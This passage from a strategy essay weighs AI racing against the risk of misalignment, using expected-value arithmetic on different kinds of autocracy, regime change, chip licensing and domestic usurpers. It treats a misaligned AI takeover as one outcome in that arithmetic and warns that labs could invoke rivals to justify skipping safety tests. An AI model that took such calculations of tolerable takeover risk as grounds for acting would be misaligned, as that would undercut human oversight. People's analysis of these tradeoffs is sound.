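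With a fanatic, the effect is the opposite. If his dominance is worth −5, reducing *q* from 60 to 20 percent lowers the value of his victory from −2 to −4. A regime's precautions mainly protect its own control, and the world benefits only if that control is better than a misaligned takeover.

### Reasons to treat all autocracies alike

Even if this arithmetic is right, one could argue that governments should treat all autocracies alike, because fine distinctions between them give a false sense of precision. Observers misclassify regimes, rulers hide their aims, and a regime may change before it gains AI dominance. Germany went from a struggling republic in 1932 to a dictatorship under Hitler within a year.

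Uncertainty about a regime's type is a reason to spread probability over several types rather than replace them with a single average, because the average depends on how likely each type is. Suppose a developmental regime worth 0.6 has a 1 percent chance of becoming a revolutionary one before it gains dominance. If revolutionary dominance is worth −5, the expected value falls only to 0.54. If it is worth −100, the expected value falls to −0.41, and the limit for racing rises from 0.4 to 1.41. In that case the chance of a change matters more than the regime's present character, and a government could watch for signs of that change, such as purges of technical experts or a new campaign to remake society.

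A second defence is that a government may be unable to act against one type of autocracy alone, because developing AI faster or signing an agreement to slow down affects every rival at once. But many other policies are narrower. The United States can license chips to the Gulf monarchies while refusing them to China. Better protection against theft mainly hinders states with skilled hackers, and safeguards against a coup protect against a usurper at home. Each policy works against a different mix of autocracies, so each has its own *V*.

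Racing can reduce one autocratic danger while increasing another. Suppose it lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of an American usurper by 3, because a secretive crash programme puts the most powerful AI in very few hands. A government that treats autocracy as one case would count a reduction of 7 points and, at a limit of 0.45, accept up to 3.2 points of misalignment risk. If it instead values Chinese dominance at 0.6 and the usurper's at 0.4, it would accept only 10 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = 2.2 points. Treating autocracy as one case therefore overstates the value of racing by almost half.

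The best reason for grouping autocracies together is that governments abuse the distinctions between them. During the Cold War, American officials often excused the crimes of friendly dictators by contrasting them with communists. Similarly, a government that wanted to sell chips to an autocratic ally could easily justify the sale by calling the ally "developmental". A simple rule against helping any autocrat gain unchecked power would be harder to bend. Governments could keep such a rule and still separate the types when they decide how much misalignment risk to accept. In that decision the broad category is just as easy to abuse, because a laboratory could compare every rival to Stalin to justify skipping its safety tests.
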